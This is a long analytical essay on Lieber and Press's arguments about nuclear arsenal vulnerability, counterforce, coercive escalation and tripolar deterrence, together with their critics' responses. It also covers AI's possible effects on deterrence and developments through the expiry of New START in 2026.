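Some critics asked why the United States would need nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces if its conventional weapons are so accurate. Lieber and Press answered in 2016 that even the largest American conventional bunker-buster explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather can spoil its aim. In 2018 they wrote that conventional weapons could destroy "most types of counterforce targets", which Carr and MacDonald called too broad and unsupported. The two statements are compatible, because weapons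 that can destroy most types of target may still not be reliable enough to destroy every target, as disarming an enemy would require.

### Sensors against concealment

Ludvik notes that mobile missiles and submarines have always been fairly easy to destroy once found. Lieber and Press think sensors are probably a greater threat to nuclear forces than accuracy is, though they admit the effect is harder to demonstrate with unclassified models.

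They describe several changes that reinforce one another. Drones, undersea sensors and cyberspying now add to what satellites and manned aircraft collect. Early spy planes and satellites took snapshots as they passed, while a drone can circle for hours and a hidden ground sensor can monitor a road junction for months. The first American spy satellite could make out objects about 25 feet across, and commercial satellites can now make out objects one foot across. The early satellite's film also had to return to Earth in a canister, so analysts sometimes waited weeks for pictures they would now receive almost at once.

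Their test case is North Korea, which hides missiles by driving them around on trucks. Using commercial mapping software, they estimated how much of the country's road network the United States could watch with radar satellites (which work at night and through cloud), drones outside North Korean airspace, and stealthy drones inside it. They found that existing satellites could image the roads around the missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that existing drones could keep the entire road network under constant observation. They left out optical satellites, ground sensors and allied satellites, all of which would help the search.

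This result is striking given how badly the American-led coalition did at finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. But it measures only how much road the sensors can see. An operator still has to tell a launcher from other trucks and from decoys, and the launcher may be in a tunnel. The satellites alone leave large gaps, since a truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour can go 60 kilometres in 90 minutes. Continuous coverage therefore depends on the drones, and on North Korea failing to shoot them down or jam them. Ludvik also points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press admit that the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

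Carr and MacDonald objected more generally that Lieber and Press had listed the improvements available to the side searching for weapons and ignored those available to the side hiding them. Hiders can jam sensor networks, attack satellites and spread their weapons over new kinds of vehicle. Because Lieber and Press had not compared the two sets of improvements, Carr and MacDonald saw no reason to think the searchers would have the advantage.

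Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, and said this was why they expected rich countries to do better than poor ones. But they argued that a mobile missile crew, which once had little to fear deep inside its own country, must now time its moves between satellite passes, deal with roadside sensors and anticipate every other way of being found. This shows that hiding has become harder, but not that a competent crew would now fail, and an attacker needs every crew to fail. In 2018 Lieber and Press said that finding mobile targets was still the biggest obstacle to a disarming strike.

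### Submarines

Saperstein thought the whole argument failed at sea, writing that no known law of physics would let better sensors prevent devastating retaliation from missile submarines deep in the oceans. Lieber and Press answered that at times during the Cold War the United States had followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They added that the submarines America is building now will have to evade whatever sensors appear over the next 30 to 40 years, and that Russia and China face a harder task because the United States leads in undersea warfare.

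In their 2016 essay, they had called complete reliance on submarines "fail deadly" because the force can go from almost entirely safe to almost entirely exposed, without its owner noticing, if an enemy learns to find the submarines. They wrote that the Soviet force went through phases of greater and lesser vulnerability, often without Soviet leaders detecting the change.

The Cold War record refutes the claim that submarines are inherently safe. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters in *International Security*, addresses the separate question of whether anyone can find American submarines today. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas complain that Lieber and Press assumed from American success against Soviet submarines that further progress in listening and computing would bring the same success against American ones. They say the analysis should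 begin with the greatest distance at which another vessel could hear an American submarine. That distance depends on how much noise the submarine makes, which is secret, though an estimate from the 1980s put the Ohio class at 90 to 110 decibels. Neither Lieber and Press nor their most comprehensive source had attempted the calculation.

Ludvik reached a similar view. He writes that secrecy prevents the article from showing how vulnerable submarines are now, though it can show how vulnerable they were in the past and could be. Snyder and Pelopidas's objection covers only the American fleet, so it doesn't rebut the claim about Russian and Chinese submarines.

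### The advice and the case against it

Harvard's Belfer Center, which edits *International Security*, wrote in a one-line newsletter summary that Lieber and Press conclude the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its nuclear forces. In the article, they are more guarded about improving counterforce. They think counterforce can be worth its dangers for a country with aggressive nuclear enemies or ambitious foreign policy goals, but may not be for one in a calmer region with modest aims.

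Lieber and Press argue that arms cuts can make nuclear forces easier to destroy. A treaty that limits only nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets an attacker has to destroy, while conventional missiles, submarine hunters and cyber weapons keep improving. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile has about a 13 percent chance of destroying all of 200 missiles, but about a 61 percent chance if a treaty has cut them to 50. Supporters of small arsenals reply that the remaining weapons could go on submarines or mobile launchers, but Lieber and Press don't believe any kind of launcher will stay safe forever. In 2016 they suggested that a mobile land-based missile might be a better choice for the American arsenal than another missile for silos.

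They accept that better American counterforce may frighten rivals into arms races or early attacks. Their main answer is that the United States will build the necessary sensors and precise weapons anyway, because its conventional forces depend on them, so holding back would limit its options and gain it little. This argument is convincing for drones and satellites, but less so for the new submarine fuse or lower-yield nuclear warheads, which the United States does not need to fight a conventional war.

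James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had rejected this approach seven years before the 2017 article. In *Managing Vulnerability*, Acton (2010) answered an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article in which Lieber and Press wanted the United States to be able to destroy any enemy missile in a hardened silo. He agreed that an enemy with more at stake would not believe a threat to destroy its cities, though he noted that American policy made no such threat. But he thought the United States could not achieve nuclear superiority and would be safer giving its enemies strong incentives for restraint in a crisis.

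His reply predates the later evidence on sensors, so it cannot address it. Lieber and Press partly agreed with him in 2016, when they conceded that "given enough time and motivation" many countries could make their forces much more survivable. If so, American counterforce would be most useful in a war that began before the enemy had adapted. Acton kept to his view as China's arsenal grew. In a 2023 article for War on the Rocks, *Two Myths about Counterforce*, he argued that a larger American arsenal would probably make the United States less secure.

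In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that publicising the weakness of Russian and Chinese forces feeds the fears of worst-case analysts in those countries. A government that fears a disarming strike has a reason to launch on warning, and warnings are sometimes false. In 1995 Russia's system misidentified a scientific rocket from an island off Norway as an American submarine missile. A real missile fired from those waters would reach Moscow in about ten minutes, leaving almost no time to check.

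Lieber and Press had answered an earlier form of this complaint in 2016. They said that Russian and Chinese analysts already follow American weapons closely, and that American leaders who do not understand why weaker countries want nuclear weapons are more likely to mistake those countries' precautions for aggression. That is a fair defence of publishing the articles. Von Hippel's point about launch on warning applies to the weapons as well, and they would be just as frightening if the articles had not been published. Von Hippel also noticed that the pair now wrote more cautiously about Russia and China than in 2006, perhaps because both countries were modernising and Russia was keeping more submarines at sea and more mobile missiles in the field.

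Past crises give some reason to doubt that vulnerable arsenals invite attack. Ludvik observes that stronger enemies could often plausibly have destroyed the forces of small nuclear powers and considered doing so, but none of those crises ended in a disarming strike. Alliances, geography, norms and, above all, the prospect of a destructive conventional war helped to prevent one.

### Artificial intelligence

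Lieber and Press mention AI only in lists of technologies that add to the effects of accuracy and sensors, and Lieber does not seem to have published a fuller argument about it. Others have developed the idea further. Continuous surveillance produces more data than human analysts can examine, and software that could reliably pick out a launcher or a submarine would address the problem that the North Korean study left open.

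Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether artificial general intelligence will break the system of deterrence that has kept the superpowers from war. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* and then in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. One possibility they consider is that AI could locate all of a country's nuclear weapons. According to their interviewer, Rodriguez, they also think AI could greatly increase nuclear danger even if deterrence survives, by setting off arms races, encouraging riskier deployments and shortening the time leaders have to respond. Von Hippel had similar fears about counterforce even without AI.

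Pimpale (2026) focuses more on production than on sensing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary also published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country well ahead in AI could then build enough to make a disarming strike realistic, while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures in time. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Lieber and Press in explaining how hardening and concealment have protected nuclear weapons.

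These are the writers' own inferences, and Carr and MacDonald's objection applies to them too. AI could help a missile crew plan its moves around satellite passes or run convincing decoys, just as it could help the other side search. Pimpale's scenario avoids this objection by assuming a wide gap between the two countries. If the gap were only a few months, the weaker side could be using the same tools before the stronger one had finished building.

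## The book on the nuclear revolution and advice on the American arsenal (2020 to 2026)

Lieber and Press reused their 2017 article as a chapter of a short book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (Lieber and Press 2020). They had first framed the manuscript more narrowly. In the acknowledgments, they describe a day-long workshop at the University of Chicago where colleagues criticised every chapter and slowly convinced them that they had written a critique of the theory of the nuclear revolution. John Mearsheimer, a Chicago professor who also expects great powers to compete whatever weapons they have, called theirs the most important book about nuclear strategy since the Cold War.

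### Why nuclear powers still compete

Talmadge, Narang and colleagues, in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, name Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser as the theory's best-known proponents. Avey (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on this book and three similar ones. If two countries both have survivable forces, neither can win a war against the other. Extra warheads and tank divisions then lose most of their value because they can't bring victory. Allies and strategic territory matter less, since neither can tip the balance. A fast-growing neighbour is less frightening, so there is less reason to attack it before it gets stronger. Even crises should be rare, because when nobody can win by force, the side that cares more usually prevails, and that tends to be the side defending what it already has.

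Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons helped prevent war between great powers, but they are puzzled that almost none of the other predictions of the theory of the nuclear revolution came true. The superpowers raced for more and better weapons, gathered allies and fought over distant countries, and today's rivalries are getting worse. Defenders of the theory have often blamed confused leaders or self-interested bureaucracies. Lieber and Press doubt that leaders could have misread their own situation for 75 years, and argue that the theory is wrong about stalemate.

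Stalemate is hard to reach. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 but had no weapon able to reach the United States until 1956. For several years after that, its long-range force was so small and exposed that American planners intended to destroy it at the start of a third world war. Lieber and Press date the Soviet Union's assured ability to retaliate only to 1962. They think the small arsenal of the 1950s helped Moscow in peacetime by making an American attack less likely, but would have made a war far worse because it gave the United States a reason to strike first and on a huge scale. Because of that danger, a country with a small, exposed arsenal will keep building.

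A country that reaches stalemate can also lose it. The historical example is the Soviet Union, whose missile submarines the United States at times tracked throughout their patrols. In another book Avey reviews, Brendan Green uses declassified documents to show that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations kept competing in this way, and used arms control talks to cap the number of Soviet weapons while protecting America's lead in quality.

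Even in a secure stalemate, a country that is losing a conventional war can still threaten to use nuclear weapons, as NATO planned to do for decades. Countries that rely on such threats want larger and more varied arsenals, and their opponents want ways to destroy those arsenals, so both have reasons to compete.

### What the critics dispute

Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of the book, object that it infers states' reasons from their actions. They argue that states can persist in mistakes, as the United States did when it refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and treated South Vietnam as a vital interest for about twenty, before giving up both positions. If any policy that lasts long enough counts as rational, they say, the argument risks becoming a tautology. They add that while American officers planned to win a nuclear war, presidents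 made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid one. Lieber and Press had cited those crises as evidence that nuclear superiority benefits the state that has it.

This criticism weakens the book's central inference but doesn't overturn it. The Soviet Union and Pakistan also competed hard, so American politics can't be the only explanation.

Craig and Amadae are less convincing when they say that Lieber and Press contradict themselves by dating mutual assured destruction from 1965 to 1990. Their objection is that President Carter signed a directive in 1980 moving American strategy towards fighting a nuclear war. But Lieber and Press use the term for a condition, which can persist while a government tries to escape it.

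The book also points out that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them, as Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and Argentina attacked British territory. Craig and Amadae reply that the theory concerns wars between two nuclear powers. Avey agrees and says the difference matters because a country facing an enemy without nuclear weapons has little reason to rush its own into readiness, and a false alarm is much less dangerous.

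Craig and Amadae's last complaint is about Lieber and Press's prediction that China would add nuclear forces and that the United States would develop ways to counter them. Craig and Amadae answer that Washington could choose not to, and that Lieber and Press were presenting a policy they favoured as a prediction. They also described China as committed to a basic deterrent. Within weeks of their review, researchers spotted the first of China's new silo fields in satellite pictures. Lieber and Press were right that China would add forces, but the silos also fit Craig and Amadae's claim that China would respond to whatever the United States did.

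Avey thinks Lieber and Press don't fully explain the absence of great-power war, and that their own evidence can help explain it. If arsenals are vulnerable, their owners will disperse them and put them on alert in a crisis. That makes accidents and false alarms more likely, and leaders who see this have good reason to stop before fighting begins. He thinks the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan is an exception consistent with this argument, because the fighting was remote and the two sides communicated clearly, which kept the risk of losing control low. This is a clever defence of the nuclear peace, but it holds only while the danger is real and no accident happens.

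He also notes that the pressure to compete varies by country. Britain and France have behaved much more as the theory predicts. The United States has the safest homeland of any nuclear power, yet it has competed harder than most. This fits poorly with Lieber and Press's argument that fear of conventional defeat drives countries to build large and threatening arsenals.

In *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, written for the think tank Defense Priorities, D'Ambruoso (2023) accepts that some of the technical claims may be right but denies that they have changed what leaders do. The United States hasn't used its advantage to attack North Korea. Russia has avoided striking the NATO countries through which weapons reach Ukraine, even though those weapons have done it great harm. This is good evidence that nuclear powers still avoid fighting each other, which Lieber and Press don't deny.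 The remaining disagreement is about what leaders already at war would do if they believed a disarming strike would work, and no such case has arisen between nuclear powers.

The book argues against abolishing nuclear weapons because the knowledge of how to make them would remain. Some readers accepted its diagnosis but rejected this conclusion. Vieluf (2021), in *Review*, recommends the book "wholeheartedly" but thinks luck has prevented a catastrophe so far, and that luck is no basis for keeping the weapons.

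The book partly agrees with *War and the Engineers*, in which Lieber had argued that politics matters more than technology. The theory of the nuclear revolution is a very bold claim about a weapon's power to change politics, and Lieber and Press reject it because states went on competing. But their argument that stalemate can end depends on technology, and according to the publisher's summary, technological change will "weaken deterrence in critical hotspots around the world." An offense-defense theorist would expect much the same when new weapons favour the attacker. The two books are compatible if technology determines what an attacker could do and politics determines whether anyone tries, which is roughly what Lieber had called technological opportunism. Even so, his position has changed. In 2000 he wrote that perceptions of the technological balance have little effect on the likelihood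 of war, but a leader who shoots first because he fears a disarming strike is acting on such a perception.

### Nuclear threats by the losing side

Lieber and Press had been writing about coercive nuclear escalation since 2009, when *Foreign Affairs* published "The Nukes We Need", the article that Acton answered. They argued that deterrence would be hardest during a conventional war, and that the United States should keep accurate, lower-yield weapons for that situation. They developed the idea in a 2013 report for a government-backed project on countering weapons of mass destruction, and in the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* essay, published in 2013 and again in 2016.

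There Lieber and Press supported their point about the fate of defeated leaders with examples: Manuel Noriega of Panama had spent 23 years in prison, Saddam Hussein was hanged, and rebels beat Muammar Qaddafi to death. They considered three responses to the danger of escalation. The United States could stay out of wars with nuclear-armed countries, which its alliances might not allow. It could fight in a more limited way, which they thought sensible but hard to keep up once a war began. Or it could maintain and improve its counterforce weapons, the option they argued for.

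Lieber and Press give a fuller history in *The Return of Nuclear Escalation* (2023). In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union and its allies outnumbered NATO's troops by about three to one. NATO had threatened to answer an invasion with an all-out nuclear attack, but this was about to become suicidal because the Soviets were building a force that could retaliate. So the alliance planned to fire a few nuclear weapons, probably short-range ones, at military targets to frighten Soviet leaders into a ceasefire, whatever the strikes did to the Soviet army. Critics asked why the Soviets would give in first. NATO's strategists answered that people defending their own countries would care more than an invader and so accept more risk.

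Lieber and Press think several weaker powers have adopted this strategy. Pakistan faces an Indian military budget six times its own, and many of its big cities lie within 100 miles of the border. About a third of its roughly 170 warheads are tactical, meant for the battlefield. Kim Jong Un said in 2022 that North Korea's nuclear forces had a second mission beyond deterring attack. China is a partial exception because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although its military documents discuss using them first if it were losing a major war.

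In 2023, Lieber and Press mostly advised restraint. If North Korea shelled the South, they wrote, the wisest response might be to destroy or capture the guns without marching on Pyongyang. They also advised American planners to minimise attacks on an enemy's leaders, command networks and nuclear forces, since such attacks would make a leader desperate.

This advice is hard to reconcile with their earlier emphasis on counterforce. A disarming strike is most likely to succeed early, before the enemy disperses its weapons, but the 2023 article advises planners not to attack those weapons at that stage. The United States could follow both pieces of advice by holding back its counterforce weapons until the enemy has used nuclear weapons, but by then the remaining launchers will probably be on the move.

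The Heritage Foundation's *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (2025) raises a similar concern but tends toward the opposite conclusion. It warns that hostile governments might expect to win a regional war because they would care more about the outcome and have more low-yield weapons nearby, and it treats America's shortage of such weapons as a large part of the problem. Lieber and Press answer this kind of argument by saying that superior forces will not deter a leader who is already cornered.

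In an essay he wrote alone about the war in Ukraine for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Lieber argued that President Putin would probably use nuclear weapons if he faced a defeat that threatened his regime. He thought the most logical attack would be about six low-yield weapons exploded in the air over dug-in Ukrainian troops. He called a disarming strike in reply "insane" and thought trading limited strikes would be foolish because Putin had more at stake, so he argued that the West should negotiate before Russia used nuclear weapons. Bunn (2026) reports in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that US intelligence agencies in 2022 put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

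Russia has not used nuclear weapons in the war. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson within weeks of Russia's announcement that it had annexed the region, and in 2024 it occupied part of Russia's own Kursk province. These episodes show that some of the Kremlin's threats were empty, but they don't refute Lieber's prediction, which applied only if Putin's regime was in danger. That condition also makes the prediction difficult to test, because he can always say that a defeat wasn't bad enough to endanger the regime.

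Fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 also tested Pakistan's strategy. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale air combat and missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. Albertson, Amato and colleagues recount that during the crisis, Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the strikes, but India did not launch an invasion, which Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons are meant to deter.

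### Three nuclear powers and the case for aiming at cities

Lieber is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In May 2023 the council published a brief by Lieber and Press on nuclear tripolarity, a world in which China joins the United States and Russia as a leading nuclear power. They spoke to SMA on the same subject that September, and have also given talks at military bases and government offices.

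They expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. That would be close to the 1,550 deployed long-range warheads that the New START treaty then allowed the United States and Russia each.

American targeting policy raises the number of warheads needed to respond to this growth. Since 2013 the United States has planned to aim nuclear weapons only at military targets, even in reply to an attack on its own cities. Many of those targets are hardened and need several warheads each, and all of those warheads would first have to survive an enemy strike. Lieber and Press estimate that if the United States only had to threaten cities with 100 powerful warheads, a total of 1,000 might be enough to guarantee that 100 survived, but that covering hundreds of military sites takes far more.

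A third power adds a problem that planners call the "third man in". If Russia attacked and the United States retaliated with most of its remaining weapons, China would then face a badly weakened opponent. Knowing this, American leaders might hold back against Russia, and if Russia and China expected that, both might act more boldly from the start. The traditional solution would be a force that could survive a Russian attack and destroy Russian military targets, then do the same against China. But a force that large could also threaten both countries' arsenals in peacetime, so both would build more weapons.

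In the brief, Lieber and Press estimate that the United States could quickly add 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 500 to 1,000 to its submarines at sea. They recommend avoiding this buildup by changing what American weapons target. They would keep and gradually improve counterforce weapons for use against small arsenals, such as North Korea's, and in limited wars. To deter a massive attack on the American homeland, they would threaten the attacker's cities. About a hundred surviving warheads would be enough to deter Russia, and about a hundred more would be enough for China.

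If only a tenth of warheads survived, as in Lieber and Press's example, the United States would need 2,000 in peacetime to have 200 left, which is more than the treaty limit. Their claim that existing forces are enough therefore depends on a higher survival rate. That is likely while American submarines stay hidden, though Lieber and Press warn against relying on submarines alone.

In 2017 Lieber and Press had argued that the United States might reasonably pursue counterforce and should be wary of arms cuts. The brief's apparent reversal comes mostly from the growth of China's arsenal. Threatening to disarm an enemy makes sense if it has 20 missiles, but much less if it has several hundred, and they still want the United States to be able to threaten countries with small arsenals in this way. The *Strategic Studies Quarterly* essay had already warned against building so much counterforce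 that it set off an arms race with Russia and China.

The willingness to threaten cities is new, though, and their reasons for it seem to conflict with their earlier work. The brief says the present policy would hardly spare civilians, because many military targets lie inside cities and many would need ground-level explosions that spread fallout. Yet Lieber and Press had long argued that accurate, low-yield strikes need cause almost no fallout. Both could be true, since a careful attack on a few remote silos is very different from retaliation with whatever weapons survive a Russian strike. But the brief doesn't discuss the extent to which better weapons could reduce the deaths in a large retaliation.

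The National Institute for Public Policy held a symposium against the idea in November 2023. The published record, *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence* (Trachtenberg 2024), quotes the brief. Keith Payne, who had also disputed the 2006 article, said the arguments repeated those that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made for "assured destruction" in the 1960s. Payne mainly objected that the enemy decides what deters it. He cited decades of studies concluding that Moscow values its military power and political control most, so a threat to the population would be a weaker deterrent as well as immoral. He also denied that American restraint would lead other countries to hold back, since Russia and China had been expanding their forces while the United States largely had not. Trachtenberg added that deliberately attacking civilians violates the law of armed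 conflict.

The speakers often argued as if Lieber and Press wanted to give up counterforce, which they don't. The legal objection is serious, as Lieber and Press concede by suggesting exceptions for reprisals or a "supreme emergency". On arms racing, Payne is right that China's build-up came before any increase in American warheads. But China could have been reacting to better American accuracy, sensors and missile defences, which an argument about warhead numbers leaves out. That possibility is also a problem for Lieber and Press if they want the United States to keep improving its counterforce weapons, because the improvements would still give Russia and China a reason to build.

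### After New START

China has since expanded its arsenal much as the brief predicted, though lately more slowly. Arms Control Today reported early in 2026 that the Pentagon put China's total stockpile in the low 600s, about the same as a year earlier, and believed warhead production had slowed. China would have to add about 90 warheads a year to reach 1,500 by 2035. It already has the launchers for a larger force, since its new silos are in addition to about 140 older or mobile intercontinental missiles. A 2026 Atlantic Council paper still cites a forecast that China will match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s.

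New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Quincy Institute says that Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and that President Trump said in January, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty no longer prevents the United States from loading the extra warheads that Lieber and Press hoped the country could do without.

The United States has meanwhile bought some of the weapons Lieber and Press favoured for regional wars. According to War on the Rocks, it has put a low-yield warhead on submarine missiles, and in 2024 Congress revived a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile that the Biden administration had cancelled. Many other people had called for both weapons, so these decisions are weak evidence of Lieber and Press's influence.

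It is less clear whether the government will reconsider its targets. Narang (2026) and a bipartisan group of experts say in *Defining U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy for an Uncertain World* that the Pentagon is conducting a closely held "mini review" of nuclear strategy. Lieber does not seem to have published anything on the treaty's end, and the brief and *The Return of Nuclear Escalation* appear to be his latest major statements on what the United States should do.
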